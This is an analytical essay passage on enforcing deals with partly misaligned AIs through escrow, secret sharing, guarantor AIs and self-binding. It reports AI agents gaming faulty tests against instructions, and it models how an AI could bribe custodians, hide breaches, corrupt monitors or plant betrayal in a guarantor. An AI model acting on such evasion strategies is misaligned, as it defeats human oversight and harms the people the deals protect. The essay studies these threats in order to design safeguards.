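*Agenda*, an essay on the infrastructure for trading with partly misaligned AIs, lists escrow-like arrangements among the steps that make it harder to back out of a deal. According to the essay, no single step would be enough when the stakes are highest, but several together might be. Much of the essay concerns human institutions that might break their promises to AIs. Binding an AI is harder than binding those institutions, because the AI keeps getting better at doing without whatever the custodians hold.

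### Hostages in trade

The idea comes from the economics of contracts. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) studied how trading partners can support an exchange with hostages, valuable things that one side puts at risk. He distinguished commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. An escrow that the AI agrees to is a commitment in this sense, while a dead-man switch aimed at its data centres is closer to a threat.

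An asset held as a hostage gives the party that handed it over more to lose by cheating. It may also compensate the victim, though compensation is no use to people who don't survive the breach. Handing over a hostage can also reveal something about the giver's intentions, but with an AI the signal would be ambiguous. An AI would part with the asset readily if it meant to comply for 40 years and expected to get it back, but also if it expected to build a replacement in five.

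In notes on Williamson's article, one reader rejects the argument altogether, because the holder of a hostage will return or destroy it depending on which suits the holder when the time comes. This is a serious problem for escrow. After a breach, the AI could offer the custodians a comfortable life in exchange for the asset. And even if the AI had complied for 39 years, people who expected it to break the deal after the last release would have good reason to withhold that release. The AI could foresee this, so it would have no reason to comply in the final year and, by the same reasoning, none in the year before.

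The custodians' decision has to depend as little as possible on what suits them at the time. Splitting control among many people and fixing the schedule in advance both help.

### An asset the AI can't replace

Data centres and power stations are useful to almost any AI, but an AI that breaks the deal can seize them, and one with its own industry can build more. Access codes are easier to protect. Manufacturers could make chips that run only with a fresh code each month, and custodians could keep the codes. But the codes are only as useful as the chips they unlock, and those chips become less useful as the AI builds better ones without locks.

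Copies of the AI held in escrow would bind it only if it cared what happened to them. Humans could also never be sure that it hadn't kept a duplicate.

The safest thing to hold may be information that the AI wants and can't work out for itself, such as records of past events. The custodians could encrypt the records and destroy the originals. Anyone could then store the encrypted version, because nobody could read it without the key. But whether an AI would give up anything for old records depends on its goals, which its makers didn't manage to choose.

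### Five custodians out of nine

The AI could bribe, threaten or kill a single custodian. Threshold secret sharing divides a key among several people so that a set number of them can reconstruct it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. Someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each custodian one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and read off the key. One custodian alone can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height.

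A five-of-nine scheme uses a curve with five coefficients:

*y* = *k* + *ax* + *bx*² + *cx*³ + *dx*⁴.

Here *k* is the key, and a computer picks the other four coefficients at random. Each of the nine custodians gets one point on the curve. Any five points determine the curve and therefore the key, but four are compatible with every possible key. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that four points don't make any key more likely than another.

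The scheme protects against both theft and loss. An AI that steals four shares learns nothing, and four custodians can die or refuse to cooperate without blocking a release. If the AI kills all nine custodians without obtaining five shares, the asset stays locked, and nobody has to decide to punish the AI.

How much this helps depends on how easily the AI can win over each custodian. The table assumes that the AI succeeds or fails with each one independently.

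| Chance of winning over any one custodian | Chance of winning over at least five of nine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% |

Nine custodians would be a weaker safeguard than one if the AI could win over most custodians. It is also generous to assume that the nine would decide independently, since an AI with no equal could threaten them all at once.

Bribery might be cheap as well. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. Custodians who sell separately are in a similar position. The AI needs only five shares, so a custodian who holds out achieves nothing if five others sell.

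The custodians could avoid this by bargaining as a group, but then the leverage would belong to them, not to humanity, and they might use it to secure a good deal only for themselves. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group controls what the AI depends on. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else depends on the AI caring about them from a much earlier point.

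The AI would also want protection in case humans withheld the asset without cause. *Agenda* suggests organisations or trust funds that would hold resources for an AI and represent its interests. If such advocates held two of the nine shares and always sided with the AI, it would need to win over three of the other seven holders. With a 10% chance of persuading each, it would succeed about 2.6% of the time. If advocates held four shares, it would need only one more holder, raising its chance to 41%. Giving shares to other AIs would raise the same doubts as making them guarantors.

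Secret sharing also gives the custodians no way to check whether the AI has kept the deal. Once five of them combine their shares, they have the whole key, so a deal with 40 yearly releases needs 40 separate keys.

### The release schedule

Suppose that the AI gives up 1 unit a year by keeping the deal, as in the running example, and that the escrow holds an asset worth 50 units. The custodians release it evenly over 40 years, so the AI gets 1.25 units for each year it complies, a net gain of 0.25 units. For now, suppose that the AI values later years as much as earlier ones.

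| Years completed | Value still in escrow | Cost of complying until the last release | What the AI gains by finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 39 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI does best by complying until the last release. After that, it saves 1 unit a year by breaking the deal and loses nothing. If the releases are automatic, the AI still has reason to comply in the earlier years, because each release makes that year's compliance worthwhile. This differs from a repeated game with a known last round, where the prospect of cheating at the end undermines cooperation in earlier rounds.

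Changing the timing doesn't remove the problem. If the custodians released half of the asset in the first ten years, the remaining 25 units wouldn't make up for 30 more years of compliance, and the AI would stop in year ten. If they held everything back until year 40, an AI that values each year's output at 99% of the year before would put the asset's present value at about 33 units. It would give up about the same amount by complying for 40 years, so even a slight doubt about the release could lead it to break the deal. Equal yearly instalments over the 40 years would be worth about 41 units to the same AI. The custodians could stretch these instalments to nearly 50 years, but beyond that each one would be worth less than the AI gives up in a year of compliance.

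These figures assume that the custodians notice every breach. Suppose instead that the AI can secretly keep the human share while reporting that it has handed it over, and that the custodians stop all further releases if they catch it.

| Chance of catching the AI in any year | Years before it starts cheating |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 40 |
| 50% | 38 |
| 20% | 33 |
| 10% | 25 |

Early on, even poor monitoring is enough, because the AI would risk losing decades of instalments if it broke the deal to save 1 unit. Near the end, it has little left to lose, so monitoring has to improve as the deal goes on. By then, the AI has probably also become better at hiding things.

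The AI may also leave early because it can build the asset itself. Suppose this would take one large project that needs the same resources however much the custodians have already released. The AI gains by breaking the deal once the project needs fewer resources than the remaining years of compliance. In one example, compliance uses one unit a year for 40 years, while the project needs 60 units at first and that amount falls by 10% a year. The AI would first gain by breaking the deal in year six, when the project needs about 32 units and the remaining compliance needs 34. A patient AI would wait until year 17, when the project needs 10 units. Including the 17 already used on compliance, it would use 27 units instead of 40. If the amount fell by only 5% a year, the project would always need more than the remaining compliance, and the AI would comply for all 40 years.

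An asset can also lose its value without anyone copying it. If better chips made the locked ones 3% less useful each year, then after eight years an instalment would be worth less than a year of compliance.

### Iran's uranium

Negotiators with Iran tried both paying in instalments and moving material to another country. Under an interim agreement signed in November 2013, Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen assets in eight instalments (Iran Watch, 2014). In return, it converted or diluted its stock of uranium enriched to 20%. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, and a higher proportion leaves less work to make material for a bomb.

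Iran had received the last instalment by August 2014. In January 2016 the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA (2016), confirmed that Iran had not enriched uranium above 5% at any declared site for two years. Iran had therefore kept to that limit for well over a year after the last payment. But it was negotiating a larger settlement for much of that time, so it still had something to gain.

Iran and six world powers agreed on that settlement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in July 2015. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Iran agreed to ship out all but 300 kg of its enriched uranium and stay at that level for 15 years. Kerry (2015) announced in *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA* that a ship had left for Russia on 28 December with over 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of low-enriched material. Iran got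 natural uranium in exchange. Kerry expected the full set of measures to increase the time Iran would need to get enough material for one weapon from less than 90 days to a year. The following month, the IAEA confirmed in its *January 2016 Board Report* (2016) that Iran had taken the required steps.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, the United States withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions even though Iran was complying. A year later, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would no longer observe the 300 kg limit. He also threatened to exceed the limit on enrichment levels in 60 days unless the remaining parties delivered sanctions relief, according to the association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*.

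On 1 July 2019 inspectors found that Iran had 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, just over the limit of 202.8 kg, which excludes the fluorine in the compound (the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) explains the conversion). The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 the total was 9,874.9 kg, about 49 times the limit, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% (*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

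Removing the old stockpile couldn't prevent this, because Iran still had centrifuges and people who knew how to build and run them. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment from May 2025 that Iran would have needed "probably less than one week" to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Even a return to the JCPOA's limits would no longer have brought that time back to a full year, since Iran had learned from operating more advanced centrifuges, and custodians can't take back knowledge.

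Iran also made the rebuilding harder to track. In June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal, and the agency permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had produced. After Israel and the United States attacked the enrichment sites in June 2025, inspectors lost access to them. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that inspectors still couldn't verify the location of the 440.9 kg, or of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium.

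The case is weak evidence about whether a stronger party keeps its word, because the United States left the deal first and Iran was never the stronger side. The uranium also wasn't strictly a hostage, since Russia had paid for it and wasn't holding it for return. The case is better evidence about how quickly a party can replace what it gave up. Under sanctions, Iran needed about six years to build a stockpile many times larger than the one it had been allowed to keep. An AI with its own factories might need much less time.

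The JCPOA was also a fixed-term deal from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service, negotiators designed its restrictions so that, for at least ten years, Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for a weapon. The limits were due to begin expiring in January 2026.

### A fixed term or a continuing supply

A fixed stock of escrowed capabilities can sustain a deal only for a fixed term. An open-ended deal would have to give the AI something of value every year.

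Some escrowed assets could keep binding the AI. Suppose custodians own a dam worth 50 units, and its electricity is worth 1.25 units a year to the AI. If they supply the electricity only while the AI complies, there is no final instalment, and the deal can continue for as long as someone maintains the dam. This works only if the AI still depends on something outside its control, so it must be unable to seize the dam or generate the same power more cheaply elsewhere.

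In Mohseni's model, this means keeping the AI's independence, *θ*, below 1. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on humans for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. Tracking this dependence would give the most useful warning for an escrow based on a continuing supply, because the supply stops binding the AI once the AI would lose less by replacing it than by complying.

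A fixed term could still be worth having. Mohseni argues that leverage gives humans the time they need to develop ways of verifying an AI's goals and enforcing its commitments. Forty years might be enough, though the work would be much harder if humans had closed their AI laboratories under the deal. They also couldn't count on refilling the escrow, because in year 40 the AI would have no reason to hand over another asset.

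The means to build a rival AI would be much harder for the AI to replace. Custodians could lock up the designs of powerful models and the machines that make advanced chips, and destroy a fortieth of them for each year the AI complies. Owning similar machines wouldn't help the AI, because it wants humans not to have them. A stored copy of the AI might serve the same purpose if the custodians could run it and turn it against the original.

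But humans still have leverage while the custodians hold enough to build a serious rival. This kind of escrow would delay the loss of that leverage, perhaps by decades, and the AI would still need another reason to keep the deal after the custodians had destroyed the last machine.

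## Check whether another AI could act as guarantor

Dead-man switches and escrows tend to weaken as the AI grows, because humans have to decide in advance what damage to threaten or what asset to lock up. Another AI of comparable strength could act as guarantor by promising to punish a breach. Because the guarantor could grow too, the penalty might keep pace with the first AI's output. The guarantor could also respond to kinds of cheating that nobody had thought of when the deal began.

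A guarantor's promise counts in the compliance test only if the guarantor can detect a breach and is strong enough to punish it. It also needs a reason to act, because fighting a powerful AI would take a lot of resources and humans would bear the loss from the breach. Finally, something must keep it from joining the stronger side, which may have more to offer.

Three kinds of AI might act as guarantor: an independent AI about as powerful as the one that made the deal, an AI that the two parties to the deal build together, and a weaker AI that is loyal to humans. None has done this before, so the closest evidence comes from people who gave up their weapons and relied on an outsider.

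### Civil wars that ended with a guarantee

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Only 20% ended in a lasting negotiated settlement, while 55% of wars between states in the same period ended through negotiation. Walter argues that the rates differ because states can make peace and keep their armies, while the sides in a civil war have to merge theirs into one. A side that has disarmed can neither enforce the terms nor survive an attack. Disarming in small steps doesn't solve this, because at some point a side can no longer defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack.

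An outside power can protect both sides through that period. Walter counted how often this worked.

| | Wars | Lasting settlement | Fought to victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Talks but no guarantee | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| No serious talks | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The two settlements without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In both countries, the leaders had no loyal armies of their own to disband, so neither side could launch a surprise attack on the other.

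Walter argues that an outsider's guarantee is credible if the outsider has its own interest in keeping the promise, is at least as strong as whoever might cheat, and visibly shows its resolve. Britain showed its resolve in Zimbabwe by agreeing to station 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers there until a new government was in place. The rebels signed only after Britain agreed to this.

The pattern could arise because outsiders offer guarantees where peace is already likely. Walter notes that it holds among the 17 wars with serious talks, and that some talks failed even after the two sides had settled everything except an outside guarantee. In Uganda in December 1985, the government and the rebels agreed on a joint army and a shared government. Britain and Canada then declined to join the peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms. But Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected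 the agreement to fail. Twenty years after Walter's work, Dwyer (2017) noted in *Window for Peace* that there was still no systematic study of the process behind such guarantees, so it remains hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from outsiders choosing the easier wars.

The way Walter classified the cases also makes the result look better than it is. She counted a very large foreign army as a guarantor if it brought peace, so the two strongest guarantees, both in Lebanon, are in the table partly because they succeeded. Without them, the count would be four out of four. She also counted a settlement as lasting if it held for five years. Sudan's 1972 settlement met that standard, though it was backed only by a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor. The emperor lost his throne in 1974, and civil war returned in 1983.

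The outside guarantors Walter describes had to stay only until a new government and army could protect everyone. Humans who have lost their leverage don't get it back after a few years, so the guarantor of a coexistence deal would have to remain able and willing to enforce it for as long as the deal lasted.

### What Ukraine received in 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal (Snopes, *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?*, 2022). Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up, and in return Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994), usually known as the Budapest Memorandum.

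The three powers reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's borders and would not attack it or put economic pressure on it. They promised to seek immediate action from the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered aggression involving nuclear weapons. They also promised to consult if any other question arose about these commitments, but none of them promised to defend Ukraine.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Britain and the United States responded with sanctions and weapons, which was more than they had promised, but they didn't send troops to fight.

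The breach was easy to detect, and the United States was strong enough to punish it. The arrangement failed on the other two points. Neither Western power had a strong enough interest in Ukraine to risk a war with Russia. Russia, the state most likely to attack, was also one of the three states that gave the assurances, and it had a veto in the Security Council, which was supposed to help Ukraine.

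The wording concealed how little Ukraine was getting. The English title uses the word "assurances", but the Russian and Ukrainian titles, which are equally valid, use words that mean "guarantees". A coexistence deal would have to spell out what the guarantor will do and how soon, such as cutting off a stated share of the AI's electricity within a week of a breach.

The memorandum is evidence of what a weakening party may accept when stronger parties write the terms. It can't show that promises to fight fail, because it contained no such promise. It also doesn't show that Ukraine would have been safe if it had kept the weapons.

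### An independent AI of similar power

An independent AI of similar power would probably detect a breach. It would already be watching the misaligned AI for its own safety, and an attack on humans would be hard to hide from it.

A guarantor could also make the AI lose far more than it gains by breaking the deal. Suppose the AI and the guarantor each produce 1,000 units a year, and humans have a fixed claim of 1 unit. If the two AIs fight, each has a 50% chance of winning, the fighting destroys a fifth of everything, and the winner takes the rest. Each can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 2,000 = 800 units a year, a loss of 200. The AI saves only 1 unit by breaking the deal, so a 0.5% chance that the guarantor would fight is enough to deter it. If both AIs grow at the same rate, the deal gets safer, because the loss from fighting grows while the human claim stays at 1 unit.

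But the guarantor would also lose 200 units a year in a fight, to defend a claim worth 1 unit to somebody else. The AI can work this out, and might put the chance of a fight well below 0.5%. A milder punishment, such as refusing to trade, would be more believable because the guarantor would lose less, but it works only if the AI still needs something from the guarantor.

Humans could offer the guarantor part of their claim in exchange for protection, but the other AI can outbid them because it can also offer the part humans need to live on. Suppose the claim is worth 1 unit a year and humans need 0.6 of it. They can offer the guarantor at most 0.4, but if the two AIs take the whole claim and split it equally, the guarantor gets 0.5.

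Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion about competition between AIs. If several of them want to work with humans, they bid up the human share, but only to the value of what humans contribute. That value approaches zero as AIs stop needing people, however many AIs there are. Thompson's competing AIs had a reason for restraint only because people could take useful work elsewhere. Mohseni adds that AIs that are copies of one model, or are run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, so two copies of the same AI would be poor guarantors of each other's deals.

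The guarantor's own safety gives it a better reason to act. If the AI became stronger by seizing what humans had, the guarantor might be its next target. But this reason is weak when the human share is small. A fixed claim of 1 unit in 2,000 makes the AI less tempted to break the deal, but seizing so little would also barely change the balance of power between the two AIs. A larger claim would give the guarantor more reason to act, but the guarantor could protect itself just as well by demanding half of what the AI seized. Russia, Prussia and Austria did something similar in 1772, when each took a piece of Poland so that none would gain on the others.

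### An AI that both sides build

The parties could try to build a guarantor instead of looking for one with the right interests. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes how two superintelligences might do this. They would supervise the construction of a third AI that they both trust, and gradually hand it power. Eventually it would be strong enough to carry out their deal itself, so neither of the original two would have to rely on the other's word. The supplement compares this to two rulers sealing an alliance by marrying and having a child, except that the AIs would understand their creation in detail.

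Handing over power gradually limits what each builder risks at the start. Suppose two builders have 100 units of power each, and each gives the new AI 1 unit per step. After ten steps it has 20 units against their combined 180, so they can still stop it if it misbehaves. After 50 steps it has 100 units, the same as their combined total. From then on it could defeat them both, and its good behaviour up to that point is weak evidence that it can be trusted, since a treacherous AI would also have waited. Walter makes this point about disarming in stages. The scheme works for two superintelligences because they can study the design and work out how the new AI will act once nobody can stop it.

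Humans can't yet make this kind of agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it requires each party to read the other minds involved and verify complicated facts about them, and people can't yet read an AI's mind well enough to tell what it will become when it matures. If humans and a misaligned AI built a guarantor together, the AI could design the guarantor to side with it after the 50th handover, and humans would see 50 successful handovers whether or not it had done so.

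Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enough understanding of AI minds would change this, so they object to doing it with present knowledge. Better methods for inspecting AI systems would help humans take part. Those methods would have to be developed before the deal closes the laboratories, and work on an AI that knows about them and may be trying to defeat them.

Humans would also have little to contribute. In the example, both builders have 100 units to hand over, so either can refuse to continue if it dislikes the design. A party with only 1 unit can't delay the project for long. If two superintelligences use the method without humans, the new AI will enforce whatever those two agreed on, which could be to divide the humans' share between themselves.

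### A weaker AI that is loyal to humans

An AI that is loyal to humans needs no incentive to protect them. It could also be good at detecting breaches, since it could check the misaligned AI's records continuously and notice gradual losses that human inspectors might miss. And it could maintain a dead-man switch, so humans wouldn't need the misaligned AI's help to do so.

A much weaker AI can't punish anyone by itself, though, so its threat would be only as strong as the switch or escrow it managed. Humans might prefer a loyal AI that could win a war, but they had agreed not to build that kind of rival.

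Walter found that a guarantor needn't be neutral. In Zimbabwe, the white minority felt safer because it thought Britain was on its side. But Britain was also far stronger than either army, whereas a loyal AI would be weaker than the AI it had to restrain.

A loyal AI that started out equal to a rival might still fall behind, because it spends resources on people. Suppose two AIs start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. The loyal one gives a tenth of its growth to humans and grows by 9%. After 50 years the loyal AI has 39% of their combined resources, and after 200 years it has 14%. Mohseni proves more generally that if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and even one cares too little about humans, the human share eventually falls to or below the level needed to match life before AI. Mohseni concludes that a single well-aligned AI isn't enough.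 A fixed claim would reduce the handicap, but the loyal AI would still have to spend resources on guarding people, while its opponent could spend the same amount on growth.

The guarantor AI might also not be loyal, because the people who built it are the same people whose training methods gave the other AI goals they didn't want. Mohseni applies this worry to every kind of enforcement. Laws that still bound an AI after humans had lost their leverage would protect people, but someone would have to enforce them. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on whether that AI cares about humans. If the enforcer is a constraint inside the AI itself, Mohseni counts that constraint as a form of alignment.

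Relying on a guarantor moves the problem of trust to another AI, but may make it easier to solve. The guarantor only needs to want to punish breaches of one written agreement, which may be easier to train and test for than human values in general. A weaker AI is also easier to study than a superintelligence. It would still be hard to find out whether the guarantor would punish a breach when doing so was dangerous and the other AI had offered it something better, because it may recognize that a test of this choice is staged.

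### Monitors from the AI population

So far the guarantor has been a single AI. In practice there might be many, with new versions replacing old ones and some assigned to watch the others. Mohseni works out when this arrangement keeps misaligned versions rare.

In the model, versions of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned version leaves humans a share *x*ₐ and keeps the rest. A misaligned version leaves humans nothing, but monitors catch it with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, so it loses *σq* on average. If *σq* is smaller than *x*ₐ, misaligned versions spread because they keep more on average than aligned ones.

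Now suppose the monitors are themselves members of the AI population, and that misaligned monitors never catch anyone. If *z* is the proportion of misaligned versions and *q*₀ is the chance of catching a cheat when every monitor is aligned, the actual chance is *q*₀(1 − *z*). More cheats mean fewer honest monitors, which makes cheating safer. Setting the average loss equal to the human share gives a tipping point:

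*z*† = 1 − *x*ₐ/(*σq*₀).

Below it, misaligned versions die out. Above it, they take over.

Suppose aligned versions leave humans a tenth of the resources, and monitors at first catch 80% of cheaters and take half of each one's resources. The tipping point is then 1 − 0.1/(0.5 × 0.8), or 75%.

| Misaligned versions | Chance of catching a cheat | What a cheat keeps, on average | What an aligned version keeps |
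|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The system survives until three quarters of its members are corrupt, but that tipping point falls if AIs get better at hiding. If even a fully honest set of monitors catches only 40% of cheats, the tipping point drops to 50%. If it catches only 20%, the tipping point drops to zero, and the first misaligned version to appear will spread. Mohseni expects detection to get worse as AIs become more capable. A smaller human claim raises the tipping point. If aligned versions leave humans 1% instead of 10%, the original tipping point rises from 75% to 97.5%.

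Mohseni also simulated a path on which AI becomes steadily more capable and independent, with only the most aligned versions acting as monitors. Humans on average fell below their pre-AI level three quarters of the way along when the mix of versions was fixed, but 29% of the way along when the more successful versions spread quickly. The figures depend on the settings Mohseni chose, but faster spreading always made this happen earlier.

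Mohseni advises taking monitors from outside the population they watch. For a very capable AI, these might be humans, who would catch less cheating, or AIs built by a separate group using different methods. Separately built AIs would be less likely to go wrong together, but they would still need a reason to report what they saw.

### Cheating among present AI agents

Experiments with present models show that bad behaviour can also spread by example, without anyone gaining resources from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), AI agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer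 that the test expected.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. The table shows how often one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated under different conditions. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
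|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer was a copy of the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of the 172 cheats it read. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. The reviewer was therefore very good at detecting cheats but did a poor job of deterring them. Rejected cheats stayed where other workers could copy them, and the reviewer could not punish anybody.

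A model that often cheated as a worker enforced the rule almost perfectly as a reviewer. This also counts against one of Mohseni's assumptions, because it suggests that a monitor willing to cheat can still catch others. But the reviewer had nothing to gain by approving cheating, whereas a misaligned guarantor might share in the proceeds.

Honest agents had more influence if they spoke up early. When the record showed a cheat but no verdict on it, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate posted a warning. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after ordinary agents first cheated, cheating had reached 30% if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. This suggests that the guarantor of a coexistence deal should respond to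 the first small breach instead of waiting for a serious one.

The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and never copied one. The choice of model for a monitor may matter more than the number of monitors.

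These agents seem to have treated an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, and often said so in their reasoning. An AI with no equal, or a guarantor facing such an AI, would have far more at stake than agents in a programming test and might weigh the gains and losses more carefully. Vaid's results are good evidence that a group of monitors can fail together even if each behaves well alone. They don't show whether a guarantor would take a bribe, because nobody offered the agents one.

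### Whether the AIs would trust each other

Misaligned AIs may also have trouble trusting one another. They may have different goals, so a pact to divide the human share has its own commitment problem. If one AI offers the guarantor half of that share, the guarantor has to rely on a partner that is in the middle of breaking an agreement. Revolutionaries who have overthrown the law often turn on each other for much the same reason. A single AI could also expose a plot by reporting it, and humans can openly offer a reward for doing so. While courts still work, humans can put that offer in an enforceable contract, which the plotters can't do with their pact.

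This is a good reason not to assume that AIs will always side with each other against people, but it is strongest early on. Once human leverage is gone, a court can't make a powerful AI pay anyone, and humans can only offer rewards from what they still hold. Some plots between AIs also need little trust. The AI could pay the guarantor in advance not to intervene, or the two could make sure each stays strong enough to punish the other later. If they can inspect each other's designs, they can form agreements that humans can't join.

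Distrust between the two AIs protects humans best if breaking the deal would give one AI a lasting advantage over the guarantor. Humans might claim land that neither AI could safely let the other take, like a buffer state between two great powers. Belgium was in roughly that position in 1914. Britain had guaranteed its neutrality in 1839 and went to war when Germany invaded, but the guarantee hadn't prevented the invasion.

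## Check whether the AI could bind itself

A guarantor protects humans only while it has a reason to act, but humans wouldn't need one if the AI could bind itself. The AI might rewrite its goals so that it no longer wanted to break the deal, or hand its power to a successor built to keep it. It might also open its code to inspection, so that humans could predict what it would do before trusting it.

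### Rewriting its own goals

An AI normally has good reason to protect its goals. An AI that wants paperclips will refuse to switch to wanting thumbtacks, because it will expect the change to produce fewer paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe an exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. An AI may end up with more paperclips if it visibly stops caring only about paperclips, because others will then treat it better.

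In one example, an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice can foresee this, so she is mean. The AI would have done better to change its goals beforehand so that breaking its promise would count as a larger loss than giving the reward.

The example based on Fearon's argument shows how much an AI might gain by binding itself. Fighting at once was worth 440 to each side, and an equal split was worth 550. Humans still fought because they expected the AI to cut their later share from 500 to 40. If the AI could bind itself to the split, and humans knew it had done so, it would gain 110.

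In the compliance test, the new goal acts as an internal penalty. Suppose the AI owes humans 1 unit a year, and its new goal counts each year of breach as a loss of 2 units. The AI then keeps the deal even if nobody is left to punish it. The chance of punishment is effectively 100%, because the AI can't hide a breach from itself. If the AI instead owed humans a percentage of its output, the penalty would have to grow with that output.

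A genuine change in the AI's goals would also tend to last, because once the AI cares about the deal, it has the same reason to protect that goal as it had to protect the old one. As an AI becomes more intelligent, it gets better at disarming a switch or replacing an escrowed asset, but it would also get better at preserving this commitment.

Miller and colleagues list three conditions for an AI to change its own goals. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goals better, which usually requires that it cares how others will treat it and that they can at least partly observe its goals. For a promise to humans, the AI must still need or fear something from them when it makes the change, and they must be able to see that the change is real. Miller and colleagues think an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably not change its goals.

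The wording of the change also matters. In another of their examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker agree to care equally about both products. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips under their shared goals. The original paperclip maker ends up working to abolish paperclips. To avoid this, an AI might refuse any later change that would be a loss by its original goals.

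That safeguard wouldn't protect humans. Dropping the human share is a gain by the AI's original goals, so the safeguard would allow it. Humans would need a different restriction, one that stops any later change from making the AI care less about the deal.

An AI that could rewrite its goals might also use that ability against humans. Miller and colleagues imagine two parties who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly can't bear to receive less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. An AI could give itself a similar aversion before negotiating a coexistence deal. It could also make itself hate giving in to threats, and a dead-man switch would then no longer deter it.

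### Successors that must honour the deal

An AI might find it easier to build a successor with the right goals than to change its own. It could train the successor to honour the deal, hand over its factories and data centres, and shut itself down. But its own developers failed to give it the goals they intended, and it could fail with its successor in the same way. Even if the AI offered the deal sincerely, the successor might ignore it.

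*If Anyone Builds It* applies this worry to an AI that simply becomes far more intelligent. The young AI may be wrong about how it will reason later, and the mature system may not consider itself bound by its earlier promises. Most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at the age of four. The comparison is loose, as the book's supplement acknowledges, because an AI that understood its own workings might be able to design its mature self, which a child can't do.

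A long-lasting deal would probably have to survive many such changes. Suppose each new generation has a 99% chance of inheriting the commitment intact. The commitment then has about a 61% chance of surviving 50 generations and about a 37% chance of surviving 100. If each handover is 99.9% reliable, the chance of surviving 100 rises to about 90%. An AI that cared about the deal would have reason to make its handovers that reliable. So the early handovers are probably the most dangerous, because the AI would be least skilled then.

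### Programs that read each other

Neither device helps unless humans can tell that the AI has used it. Game theorists have studied an extreme version, in which programs play a game for their owners and each can read the other's code first.

The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player gets 1 more by cheating, whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet once and can't see each other's plans both cheat.

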